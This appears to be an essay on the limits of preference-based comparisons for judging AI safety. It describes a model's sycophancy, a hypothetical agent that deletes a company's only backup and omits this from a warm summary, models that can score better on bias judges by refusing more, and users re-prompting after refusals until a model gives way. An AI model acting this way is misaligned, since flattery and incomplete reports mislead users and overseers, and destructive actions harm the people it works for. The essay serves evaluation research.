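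Before the release, OpenAI's automated evaluations were positive. In an A/B test, where some users get the new version while others keep the old one, the users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to go ahead because of the user results. It later called this the wrong decision.

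Sycophancy is especially hard to judge for the person receiving it. Someone who has just been told that their plan to quit their job is brave will probably enjoy the response, and any harm will come after the test is over. An outside reader might notice the problem more easily, particularly after seeing the model praise several bad plans in a row.

The episode shows that a model can become more popular and less safe in the same update. It doesn't show that a blind safety comparison would have failed, because the users in the A/B test were not rating safety. The testers' warning looks more decisive in hindsight than it could have at the time, since an impression that something is "off" is hard to measure. OpenAI could have followed up on the warning by testing directly whether the new model agreed with users who were wrong.

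### Failures that two responses seldom show

Even raters who judge safety perfectly can miss a model's rare failures, because they judge only the responses they see. Suppose model A gives dangerous instructions in one of every 1,000 responses and model B in one of every 10,000, while raters like their other responses equally. A is ten times as likely to fail, but this lowers its win rate against B by less than 0.05 percentage points. A thousand comparisons would probably include one dangerous response or none, and by the rule of three, even a thousand safe responses could not rule out a failure rate of 0.3%.

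People who want a forbidden answer also don't stop at one response. If a model refuses a request 95% of the time, a rater will nearly always see a refusal, but someone who makes the request ten times has a 40% chance of getting at least one answer, assuming the attempts are independent. In the GPT-3.5 Turbo conversations that Kireyev studied, 41% of the messages after a refusal were empty. An empty message made the model respond again, and the new response frequently contained what it had refused to provide. Attempts to trick the model appeared in 17.3% of the non-empty messages after a refusal, compared with 4.6% after an answer.

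Pasch excluded conversations with more than one turn, partly to keep such attempts out of the data. This made the votes easier to interpret but removed the conversations that test a model's safeguards the most.

Some harm is visible only in the whole conversation. A stalker could ask a model where someone works, then when staff there usually finish work, then for the quietest route from the office to the station. Each answer might look harmless to a rater who saw only that one. A model that recognised the pattern and refused the third request might even lose the comparison on that request for being unhelpful.

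Long tasks create similar problems for agents, which are language models that use tools such as a web browser or command line to carry out a task in many steps. If each action has a 0.1% chance of causing harm, an agent that takes 200 actions has an 18% chance of causing harm at least once. A rater comparing single actions would almost never see a harmful one.

An agent's final message can also omit harmful actions. Suppose two agents clear space on a company's server. One deletes temporary files and reports this in a dry sentence. The other also deletes the only backup, then writes a warm, well-organised summary that doesn't mention the backup. Raters who compare only the messages will probably prefer the second agent. To judge safety, they would need to see the list of actions and the state of the server afterwards.

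Raters can compare complete records of what two agents did, but this is slow. Once the agents take different actions, they face different situations, so raters can't compare them step by step as they would in a chat. If each pair of records takes half an hour to read, the 263 judgments needed to detect a 60% win rate would take more than 130 hours. A program can check more reliably, and in less than a second, whether the backup still exists, but somebody has to think of that check in advance.

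A fixed set of prompts can also miss changes in how people behave. In *User preferences for large language model refusals*, Kireyev and Vitorino (2025) used Arena votes to model both which response users prefer and whether they make risky requests at all. They note that refusals can affect both. If people learn that one model is permissive and take their risky requests to it, that model will fail more often in use than a test that gives every model the same prompts would predict.

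### When a preference does support the safety claim

A blind comparison by experts can still meet all three premises if the safety claim is narrow enough. For example, in OpenAI's attack-planning test of GPT-5 and o3, security experts judged safety directly, on attacks they had written themselves. They found a clear difference between the models, although both had scored almost perfectly on an automated test.

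Experts notice differences that a pass-or-fail grade doesn't record. Two responses may both be acceptable under a written policy, while one gives an attacker a better idea of what to try next. An expert can also explain that difference, and the explanation may be more useful to the developer than the vote. If several experts independently mention the same missing safeguard, the developer has something specific to fix.

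*Preferred, Not Safer* showed with clinicians that expertise doesn't make up for a vague question. A fair test therefore asks experts about a particular harm and uses prompts designed to expose it. Such a test might show, for example, that security experts found one model's chat responses about attack planning safer than another's. That finding would help a developer decide whether a new training method has reduced that risk, but it wouldn't extend to medical errors or to an agent with access to a company's files.

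### What to measure alongside it

A developer who wants to make a broader claim needs other evidence, chosen to cover what the raters could not judge.

| Measurement | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Violation rate, with severity grades | Whether the winner is safe in absolute terms, and how bad its failures are |
| Refusal rates on harmful and harmless prompts, reported separately | Whether a model won or lost because of how often it refuses |
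| Expert fact-checks on a random sample | Persuasive errors that the raters missed |
| Many responses to each of the hardest prompts | Rare failures, and refusals that give way after a few attempts |
| Conversations in which the user is wrong or wants reassurance | Sycophancy |
| Long conversations and simulated tasks with tools, scored on the outcome | Harm that builds up over several steps, or that the final message leaves out |
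| Monitoring after release | Requests and kinds of misuse that nobody included in the tests |

Refusal rates need to be reported separately because refusals can affect other safety scores without being visible in them. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) examined how automated measures of bias treat responses that decline to answer. A judge based on the Mistral model flagged 2% of one set of 63 refusals and none of another set of 91. A model can therefore improve its score from such a judge by refusing more often. Two judges based on Gemma, however, flagged most responses, whether or not they were refusals. Including refusals raised the bias ratio from one word list and lowered it for another. Publishing the refusal rate lets readers see how much of a change in the score could come from refusals alone.

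Measurements of preference and safety will sometimes disagree, and averaging them would let a large gain in popularity cancel out a small increase in dangerous responses. Requiring a minimum level of safety before considering preference avoids this. OpenAI made a similar commitment after the GPT-4o update. It said it would block a release when indirect measurements or testers' impressions indicated problems such as deception or unreliability, even if users liked the new model in A/B tests.
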